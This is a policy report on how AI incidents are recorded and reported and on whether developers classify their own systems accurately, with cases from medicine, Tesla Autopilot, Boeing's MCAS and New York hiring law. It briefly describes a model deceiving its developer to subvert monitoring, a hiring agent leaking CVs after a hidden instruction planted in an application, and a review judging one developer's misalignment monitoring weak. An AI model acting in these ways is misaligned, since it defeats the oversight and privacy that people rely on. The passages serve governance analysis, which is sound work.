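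- The version of the model and the system prompt, since an update might have caused the problem without any change in use.
- The connected tools, since an assistant that can send rejections does more damage than one that only suggests an order.
- A measure of total use, such as the number of shortlists that month.

People most often overlook the last item. Ten complaints from a thousand shortlists would be alarming, while ten from a million might mean the system works better than the recruiters did. If complaints double in a year, the assistant may have got worse, or twice as many employers may have bought it.

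Reports also accumulate slowly when victims cannot see the cause. Suppose one shortlist in a hundred wrongly excludes somebody, and one in fifty of those people suspects the software and complains. On average, employers would produce 5,000 shortlists for each complaint. A car crash is much harder to overlook, so incident reports should work better for vehicles than for office software.

### What the public databases record

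The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, records events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. Most entries are based on news stories. Each entry gives a date, a short description, the alleged developer and deployer, and the people affected. Researchers have also labelled some entries with details such as the system's goal and the likely technical failure.

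The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from the news. The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system causes harm, and a hazard if harm is only possible. In 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, only seven of which are mandatory. The optional criteria cover topics such as the economic setting, the model and the system's task.

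The FDA's device-event database, MAUDE, contains reports from manufacturers, hospitals, doctors and patients. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it recurred. MAUDE comes closest to recording drift because a report can include a code for off-label use and the device's clearance number, which can be used to look up its permitted use.

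| Needed to show drift | AI Incident Database | OECD reporting framework | FDA device-event database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed use | Only if the description mentions it | Only if the description mentions it | Through the clearance number, if given |
| Actual use | If journalists found out | Partly, through the system's task and setting | In the narrative, or by the off-label code |
| Version | Rarely | Optional details of the model | Device identifiers, often without the software version |
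| Connected tools | Only in free text | Only in free text | Sometimes, as other products in use |
| Total use | No | No count of uses | No |

Researchers can't calculate an incident rate from any of the three, because none counts the times nothing went wrong. They can still use the three to find a type of failure nobody had thought of, then ask the developer or deployer for the missing details.

### What medical reports have shown

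In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined how well the FDA's database works for AI by linking 823 cleared AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A handful of products accounted for almost all the reports, and the great majority of devices had none. Most of those devices may be very safe, or nobody may have recognised their errors as reportable events.

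The second explanation is plausible because the database suits failures that happen to one patient on one day, such as a broken pump. If an image-reading program becomes slightly less accurate because a hospital's patients have changed, it may miss a few more tumours each month without any single miss looking like a malfunction. Babic and colleagues found that the reports often lacked important information and that their categories did not capture such problems.

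A Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (2026), shows how hard incident reports are to interpret even when there are many of them. It examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The device had been on sale for about three years when its manufacturer, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. In those years, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the announcement, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Reported injuries included a punctured skull base and strokes after damage to an artery.

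That is roughly 25 reports a year after the change, compared with fewer than three before it. But if surgeons also used the device nine times as often, the number of reports per operation would hardly have changed. The FDA's reports do not give the number of operations. They are also unverified, and surgeons may report more problems once a device attracts publicity or lawsuits. Other parts of the device may have changed in the same period, and a report may not show whether the AI feature was in use or affected what the surgeon did. Sinus surgery carries some risk of these injuries even without a navigation system.

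Reuters did not establish that the AI caused the injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, said there was no credible evidence that it had, and that the reports showed only that the device was in use when something went wrong. That is a fair description of the reports, but it does not show that the device was safe. An investigator could use the device's logs and the total number of operations to compare injury rates in similar operations with the AI feature on and off. The increase in reports was a good reason to make that comparison well before 100 had arrived.

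A smaller case more directly involves use outside the assessed population. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Practical guidance to Post-market surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools* describes a hospital that used AI to move abnormal CT head scans to the top of the radiologists' list. The tool was not cleared for children. During a busy shift, a child with bleeding inside the skull had a scan. The radiographer saw the abnormality but did not raise it, assuming the tool would flag it. A radiologist found the scan several hours later.

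The tool's own records might have shown nothing wrong, since it had not been designed to assess the scan. Staff had misunderstood what it was doing. People discovered this within hours because a radiologist eventually reads every scan, whereas nobody routinely re-reads the CVs of rejected applicants. The hospital kept the tool for adults and changed its system so that all children's head scans went to the top of the list.

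Staff reported the event internally and discussed it at local meetings, which was enough to fix the problem in one hospital, but other hospitals with the same tool would not necessarily hear of it. The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to also report adverse incidents to the UK medical regulator, whether or not the vendor is involved, and to share audit findings across hospitals. UK rules also require an inventory of software that helps interpret X-ray and CT images, including each program's current version and installation year. Attaching the inventory entry to each incident report would supply one of the items that the FDA's database often lacks.

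### Autopilot outside its intended conditions

The best-documented case of out-of-scope use is Tesla's Autopilot, which combines cruise control with Autosteer, a feature that keeps the car in its lane. The owner's manual said that Autosteer was for use on controlled-access highways by fully attentive drivers, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

The first known US death in a car using Autopilot came in May 2016, when a Tesla hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway that was not controlled-access. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. Later that year the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

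In June 2021, NHTSA ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system had been active within the previous 30 seconds. That August it opened a new investigation, after linking 11 crashes since 2018 in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. By the time it expanded the investigation in June 2022, it had analysed 106 crashes in detail. In about a quarter of them, the main factor appeared to be use of the system in conditions where the manual warned of limitations, such as other kinds of road, rain or ice.

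By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver could have avoided.
- In 145, the car left the road in low-traction conditions such as rain.
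- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident.

NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role, and it concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. A single crash could easily have been blamed on an inattentive driver, but hundreds of reports showed that the same kind of inattention kept recurring. The reports did not give the rate of crashes per mile.

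The car's telemetry, the data it sends to the manufacturer, could not supply a reliable rate either. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received crash data when an airbag or similar device had fired, and only if the car had a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna, so Tesla did not learn of every severe crash. Nationally, airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. If Tesla's crashes were similar, telemetry would have missed around four-fifths of them.

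Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, more than seven years after the Florida crash and 28 months into the investigation open at the time. Records of where drivers switched on Autosteer might have revealed use on unsuitable roads much sooner, because a car can log its location without crashing. Crash reports were still necessary to show how much harm the misuse was doing.

Tesla carried out the recall through a software update that added more prominent warnings and further checks when drivers used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the update was adequate. Cars had crashed after receiving it, owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could reverse that part. In May 2024 NHTSA told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes involving updated cars. Tesla stopped offering Autosteer as standard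 on new cars in the United States and Canada in January 2026, but this did not resolve whether the update was adequate for cars already on the road.

### Which incidents companies must report

The EU, California and New York have four sets of rules for AI incidents in force or scheduled, and all four focus on serious harm or extreme risk.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Is harmless out-of-scope use reportable? |
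|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Little practical effect before the high-risk rules apply, from December 2027 | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | No |
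| EU Code of Practice | In operation for signatories | Similar harms or a serious cybersecurity breach, involving a systemic-risk model | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No, but reports may include data on near misses |
| California, SB 53 | In force | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, for imminent risks | No |
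| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for imminent risks | No |

An online edition of *Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, and the July amendments did not change that article. However, it has little to apply to until the postponed high-risk rules take effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* adds that the Commission had not published its final guidance on incident reports, and that several countries had yet to appoint the authorities that would supervise some systems.

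The EU deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, or of its model's involvement, so they do not limit how long a problem can go unnoticed. Deployers can shorten the delay by alerting the provider. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would require them to do so within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident, and to take on the provider's reporting duties if they cannot reach the provider.

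The draft also protects some of the evidence investigators would need. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. The European Commission says these alterations can include software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files. The hiring vendor could not quietly restore an old model after a discrimination complaint, leaving the inspector to test a system that no longer had the problem.

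The American laws require much less detail in reports. Under SB 53, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four items for New York. Neither list includes the assessed use, the version, the connected tools or the total amount of use, although a developer could put some of these in the description.

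The American laws also cover a much narrower set of events. A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Critical safety incidents include harm from such a risk, and deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes one trigger that does not require harm, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that did this would have gone well beyond its assessed behaviour, but the rule would not cover a recruiter who asked a model for a shortlist of candidates.

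Under New York's law, a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may also describe the limits of the developer's knowledge, according to the governor's signing message, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This is realistic, since developers may know little about what others do with their models, but it means that reports on modified models may contain the least information about how people were using them.

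### When out-of-scope use causes harm

Use beyond what was assessed can fall outside Article 73 even when it harms someone. In paragraph 14 of its draft guidance, the European Commission limits reportable incidents to those in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use" and unexpected user errors.

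A provider could be required to report a customer's unexpected use even when it is reasonable not to hold the provider responsible for it. An authority that wants early warning of new uses most needs reports of unexpected ones, because the provider's risk assessment will not have covered them. Under the draft, a provider could decide that a use was unexpected and not report it, leaving the authority without the information it would need to challenge that decision.

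Providers may easily decide that a misuse was unforeseeable. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organisations do not systematically list how people could misuse their systems. A vendor that had never considered that recruiters might use its tool to rank applicants might be surprised when they did, although anyone who has watched a recruiter handle four hundred applications could have predicted it. Authorities could reduce this problem by judging foreseeability from the product and its setting instead of from the provider's own list.

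Incident reporting has a further gap in the case of the hiring assistant, because Article 73, like the Act's monitoring duties, does not cover an exempt summariser. An employer that turns it into a ranking tool may have to report incidents itself, but may not realise that it has become the provider. The European Commission would also count only significant, large-scale interference with people's rights, though it gives a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender as an example of a reportable infringement.

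Under the draft, the EU would also not collect reports of medical device and vehicle incidents in one place. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, so a manufacturer would report a surgical injury under medical device rules instead. AI components in motor vehicles fall outside Article 73 altogether. This avoids duplicate reports, but an official looking for a pattern across hospitals, roads and offices would have to combine several databases with different fields.

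### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Aviation has collected near-miss reports for decades. In the United States, pilots and other staff can report confidentially to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations if they report them within ten days. Kris Shrishak argued for a similar approach to AI in *How to deal with an AI near-miss: Look to the skies* (2023).

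Reports of near misses are useful because near misses are usually more common than accidents, and someone can act on them before anybody is hurt. If the hiring assistant drafted rejections for 40 qualified applicants and a recruiter stopped the emails, a report could warn other employers before their software sent similar ones. The Royal College of Radiologists already includes events that almost caused an injury in its definition of an adverse incident.

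The Code of Practice requires signatories to report serious incidents, but not near misses on their own. The European Commission says an incident report should include patterns that can reasonably be connected to the incident, and it lists individual or aggregate data on near misses among them. Signatories must also look for incidents in news stories, social media, research and incident databases, and tell users and downstream companies how to report them, so they already have to collect some of the relevant information.

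Even a rule requiring reports of near misses would not cover some changes of purpose. If recruiters use the summariser to rank candidates and every ranking happens to be fair, there is no near miss to report, even though nobody has assessed the system for that use. The rule would have to require reports of the new use itself.

The main practical objection to requiring reports of new uses is the burden. The European Commission defends its focus on serious incidents partly on the grounds that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that required no action. Suppose 500 employers start ranking applicants with a vendor's summariser, and each makes 300 requests a month. Reporting every request would produce 150,000 reports a month. One notice from each employer would produce 500 in total, and a monthly count from the vendor would be a single document. A rule on new uses could therefore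 add little work if it required only changes in use and totals, with details on request.

Companies also worry that a report will help somebody sue them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, reporting a serious incident involving a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps, but it does not by itself stop claimants from using the facts in a report. Fuller protection would encourage candour, as it has in aviation, but it could also make it harder for injured people to get compensation. One compromise would protect prompt reports of near misses, where nobody has a claim for injury, and leave reports of actual harm available to courts.

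CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain SB 53 incident reports through records requests. The governor and legislators can see them, possibly with trade secrets removed, and the state will publish an annual report on incidents from 2027. Confidentiality may lead developers to disclose more, but an employer that uses the same model may not learn of a relevant failure until the annual report, if it is included. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents wider access to incident reports as one way New York goes further than California.

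### Records for agent incidents

When an agent causes harm, an investigator needs more information because the mistake may have occurred several steps before the damage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three groups. System factors include the training data and the agent's design. Contextual factors include the instructions and outside material the agent receives. Cognitive factors concern how the agent perceives, reasons and acts, for example when it misunderstands a request.

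Suppose the hiring agent emails applicants' details to a stranger. A hidden instruction in a CV would be a contextual factor, and the agent's failure to recognise it as hostile could be a cognitive one. If the developer had trained the agent to follow any instruction it found in a document, that would be a system factor. A news story about the leak would probably mention none of these factors, because the evidence for them is in private records.

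Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping activity logs, documents about the system and information about its tools. They distinguish what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep for investigators who ask. With good documentation, these records could show the assessed use, the actual use, the version and the connected tools. Someone would still have to add the total number of times the agent had done the same task.

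The distinction between reporting and retaining also answers part of the confidentiality objection. The logs may contain CVs, browsing histories and the agent's written reasoning, so publishing them would create a second leak. If the logs still exist, an investigator could examine them under restrictions and publish only the cause. The AI Act requires automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, while signatories to the European Commission's Code commit to keeping information they have gathered about serious incidents for at least five years. If an applicant learns after eight months that an agent rejected her, the employer may already have deleted the log that would have shown why.

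## Do developers classify their own systems accurately?

Most duties to monitor, log and report apply only to high-risk systems, and under the AI Act the provider decides whether its own system is high-risk. If the hiring assistant's vendor wrongly exempts it, many of the safeguards against later drift will never apply. Nobody knows how often providers will get this wrong, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The nearest evidence, from a New York hiring law, an aircraft certification and one AI company's report on its own models, gives good reasons to doubt self-classification but doesn't provide an error rate.

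### How the EU exemption works

Article 6(3) covers systems whose purpose is on the Annex III list of high-risk uses. A provider may exempt such a system if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents or sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work a person has already completed, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report.
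- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's unusual marks. It must not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions for an official.

The European Commission's draft guidelines do not require a separate estimate of risk once a system meets a condition for exemption. But they interpret the conditions narrowly, because an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A procedural system may not label material "useful" or "less useful", and a preparatory one may supply general information but may not evaluate the case.

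The CV summariser fits these conditions badly because leaving information out of a summary is close to labelling it less useful. Its output is also about one applicant, so it is hard to describe as general information.

Even a system that meets a condition for exemption is high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. In a description of a job candidate, "seven years as a nurse" is probably only a fact, while "reliable, with leadership potential" is an evaluation. An engineer could therefore end the exemption by adding the line "comment on the candidate's strengths" to the system prompt.

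Two law firms expect few hiring tools to qualify for the exemption. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) argues that systems used in recruitment and credit assessment usually perform some profiling. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* also concludes that the exemption offers employers limited relief. If they are right, a long list of exempt recruitment tools would suggest that developers had misclassified some of them.

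A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before releasing the system. Under the draft guidelines, the document states the system's purpose, why that purpose is on the high-risk list, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. The provider must then register the system in an EU database under Article 49(2) and give the assessment to the authorities on request.

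These duties have a large gap, because a provider needs the exemption only if it accepts that its system's purpose is on the list. A vendor that sells an "office summarising tool" and says recruitment is not an intended use writes no assessment and doesn't register the system. Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, that claim could fail if the vendor's marketing contradicted it, but someone would have to check the marketing.

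Under Article 80 of the AI Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an authority must evaluate a system classified as exempt if it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk. If it finds that the system is high-risk, the authority orders the provider to comply by a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements.

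Under Article 80, a provider that makes an honest mistake and corrects it in time is not fined. This is fair to a small company struggling with unclear rules. But it also helps a company that exempted a doubtful system on purpose, because the company can call the decision a mistake and the authority has to prove otherwise.

### The dispute over registration

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing registration for exempt systems. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), it said this would reduce the burden on providers whose systems perform only narrow or procedural tasks. It estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million for the whole package of amendments, not just this change.

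The argument for abolition was that exempt systems do not pose a significant risk if their providers have applied the conditions correctly. Providers would still have had to write the assessment and show it to an authority on request, but an authority cannot request the assessment of a system it does not know about. The EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, advised against abolition in a joint opinion in January 2026. They argued that it would reduce accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption without good grounds.

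The European Union's July regulation kept registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for claiming the exemption or list the countries where they offer the system. They must still give their contact details, the product's name, intended purpose and status, and the condition they rely on, and keep this information up to date.

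The compromise keeps the most useful part of the register, the record that a system exists and what its provider says it is for. An inspector can compare that entry with the vendor's website, much as the FDA compared advertising with clearances in its warning letters. But a researcher who reads "preparatory task" can no longer see why the vendor thinks its summaries do not influence recruiters, and a national authority cannot tell from the entry whether anyone sells the product in its country. The provider has to write out its reasons anyway, so copying a short summary into a form would have taken little effort.

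The register will also miss some kinds of drift. If the vendor adds a ranking feature, it should update the entry or lose the exemption, but the entry stays the same if recruiters start ranking applicants by themselves.

### What a wrong label could save

Suppose that treating the hiring assistant as high-risk would cost its vendor €300,000 in tests, documents and legal advice. Suppose also that a vendor caught with a wrong label would lose €3 million in total. Both figures are invented for illustration. On a purely financial calculation, the low-risk label pays as long as the saving exceeds the expected loss:

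break-even chance of detection = saving ÷ loss if caught = 300,000 ÷ 3,000,000 = 10%

| Chance of being caught | Saving | Expected loss | Net result of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €300,000 | €60,000 | €240,000 gain |
| 10% | €300,000 | €300,000 | Nothing |
| 20% | €300,000 | €600,000 | €300,000 loss |

The vendor has to weigh the saving against the chance of being caught at any point in the product's life. If an authority had a 3% chance of catching the vendor each year, the chance over five years would be about 14%, and a one-off saving of €300,000 would no longer be worth the risk.

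For a small vendor, though, €3 million is probably too high. The AI Act caps fines for breaching a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. The July regulation extended the lower cap to somewhat bigger firms. A vendor with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined at most €600,000. If that were its only loss, using the wrong label would save it money on average until the chance of detection reached 50%.

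The fine would rarely be the only loss. A rejected applicant might sue, and the publicity could cost the vendor more than the fine. Customers also have reason to care, because an employer that buys a wrongly exempted tool may face claims over its hiring decisions. Osborne Clarke advises providers to assess their systems thoroughly because customers who disagree with the classification will not buy them. The Commission encourages customers to check the exemption in the EU database. A large bank with a legal department may well do so, but a restaurant chain that needs to hire many waiters quickly probably won't.

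The calculation also assumes that the vendor knows the correct classification. A vendor may treat a system as exempt in good faith because the rules are unclear, or choose a stricter category than necessary out of caution. A higher fine would make the cautious vendor more cautious without making the rules clearer.

### How consistently people apply the categories

Two early studies suggest that honest uncertainty about how to classify a system is common. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, used drafts of the AI Act to classify 106 business systems (*AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*). It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as lower-risk, and could not clearly place the remaining 40%. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), Hauer, Krafft and colleagues had computer scientists and lawyers classify systems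 from a German database. They estimated that the Act would regulate about 30% of the systems, but often found it unclear whether a provision applied.

Both studies used drafts of the law and came before the Commission's examples, which may have settled some of the unclear cases. They also measured how often classification was difficult, not how often companies with money at stake chose the classification that suited them.

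A blind comparison of providers' labels with those of independent reviewers would be better evidence, but it would have to allow for agreement by chance. If two reviewers each exempt 80% of systems at random, they will agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Agreement on 84% would be halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The reviewers should also see the product itself, because a provider's description may leave out the feature that makes the product high-risk.

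### New York's hiring-algorithm law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Each employer decides whether its own tool is covered. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by race and sex, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

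In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for employers' published audits and notices to applicants as if they were applying for jobs. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 with an audit (about 5%) and 13 with a notice (about 3%).

Those figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools. Others may have sent the notice by email or post, which the law allows, or put the audit on a page the students did not find. An employer may also have used a tool and decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law did not cover it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many were required to.

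Wright and colleagues found no reliable source for how many of the 391 used a covered tool, so the compliance rate is unknown. With 18 published audits, nearly half of those users would have complied if 10% of the 391 used one, but only about 9% would have if half did.

The city's definition makes the number even harder to find. A tool is covered if the employer relies only on its score or ranking, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same ranking software and have different duties because one says its recruiters give more weight to interviews. If recruiters used the hiring assistant to produce a shortlist, the law would apply only if they gave the shortlist enough weight, which an applicant has no way of knowing.

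The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. A ratio of 0.8 means, for example, that a tool selects 24% of women and 30% of men. The tools may be that even-handed, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for non-compliance at $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case could cost far more. An employer might therefore prefer a fine to publishing evidence against itself, or might avoid running an audit at all.

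Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, when the law had been in force for more than a year. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and they describe extensive difficulties in locating them. The city keeps no central collection of audits.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, had more access than the researchers. In December 2025, the Comptroller's office published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the office called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post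 an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

A software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the department examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. It also reports that the department had received two complaints in two years, and that when the auditors made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, staff sent only three to the right place.

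The gap between one problem and 17 is the best evidence here that a regulator can miss a lot when it relies on what companies disclose. The gap can't be used as an error rate for self-classification, because the auditors found potential violations and 32 companies are too few to represent the city. The low number of complaints, two, is weak evidence that companies complied, since applicants rarely know that software has screened them and the helpline often misdirected callers. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

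Disclosure can be incomplete even without a profit motive. In a separate review of the city government's own AI, the Comptroller found that New York still relied on its agencies to report their tools and had no complete inventory as of April 2026. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that some of the risk assessments are voluntary. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The city was due to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June to evaluate such tools and take complaints, but by August it had announced little beyond a budget for six positions.

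### A limited function that gained authority

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a correct early assessment can become dangerously wrong. Its larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the original design, MCAS activated only at high speed and only when two kinds of reading were abnormal, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two levels below catastrophic.

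In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, to work at low speeds. The new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as the original, and a reading from a single sensor could trigger it. False sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

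The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not updated the certification documents to reflect the changes to MCAS. The documents that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received also contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change but key certification engineers did not. Boeing employees did part of the certification work on the FAA's behalf under a long-standing arrangement.

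Boeing had a financial reason to present the changes as small. The House of Representatives' transport committee reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on training. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022.

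The same could happen with the hiring assistant if its vendor assessed it as a summariser, then let it send rejections without updating the assessment. But the comparison has limits. Boeing changed MCAS before the FAA certified the aircraft, so the case shows drift during development, not after release. Boeing also designed the change and could express it in degrees, whereas recruiters can come to rely more on a summariser without telling the vendor, and no single number measures that reliance. Crash investigators had flight recorders and two wrecks to examine, while an unfair shortlist leaves much less evidence, and no authority would have certified an exempt system.

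### A low-risk conclusion with a weak argument

Frontier developers also classify their own models, although they usually estimate the risk instead of choosing a legal category. Anthropic's risk report concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR reviewed this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), and its best guess was that Anthropic was right.

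METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had also shown METR examples withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

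A correct label can therefore rest on a poor argument, and the reason matters when the system changes. The conclusion that a model is safe because it cannot do much harm may not hold for the next model, while a conclusion based on working safeguards might. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had chosen the right label would have missed the poor argument. METR's review also shows the value of letting outsiders see unpublished evidence, though one review of one company cannot show how accurate developers are in general.

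### Two accounts of the OpenAI dismissals

Outside reviewers depend partly on what a developer's staff can tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides of the dispute.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had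 discouraged open disagreement on safety.

It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. A company may legitimately restrict what its staff share, because details of an unreleased model could help competitors or hackers. But even if the researchers did break a rule, their colleagues may now be more hesitant to tell an evaluator that an internal risk assessment looks wrong. Developers could reduce this hesitation by agreeing with evaluators in advance on what staff may discuss, and by giving evaluators a contact outside the team that wrote the assessment.

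### Comparing the remedies

Random audits would do the most to fill the gap in the evidence. Suppose the EU register lists 1,000 exempt systems, 5% of them wrongly, and an authority examines 60 chosen at random each year. The authority would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error each year, and after a few years it would have a fair estimate of the error rate. But each vendor would have only a 6% chance of being audited in a given year, below the 10% break-even point in the earlier illustration. Over five years the chance rises to about 27%, which might be enough to deter a vendor that expected the auditors to recognise a wrong label.

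Article 80(8) already lets authorities carry out checks using the register, so they could start such audits without a new law. They would also need to sample unregistered products, such as those in app stores and on vendors' websites. Otherwise, the audits would cover only companies that had admitted their systems were close to being high-risk.

Outside classification would remove the provider's conflict of interest before release, rather than look for its effects afterwards. It would also be slow and expensive if it applied to every tool that sorts documents. A narrower rule could require an outside opinion only for exemptions in recruitment, credit and a few other areas where profiling is common. The European Commission already invites providers to put doubtful cases to its AI Act service desk or to the authorities, and publishing the answers would help vendors with similar products. Outside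 reviewers can still rely on out-of-date documents, as they did with the 737 MAX. An outside classification would therefore need an expiry date, or the provider would need to seek a new one when the system gained a tool or a new function.

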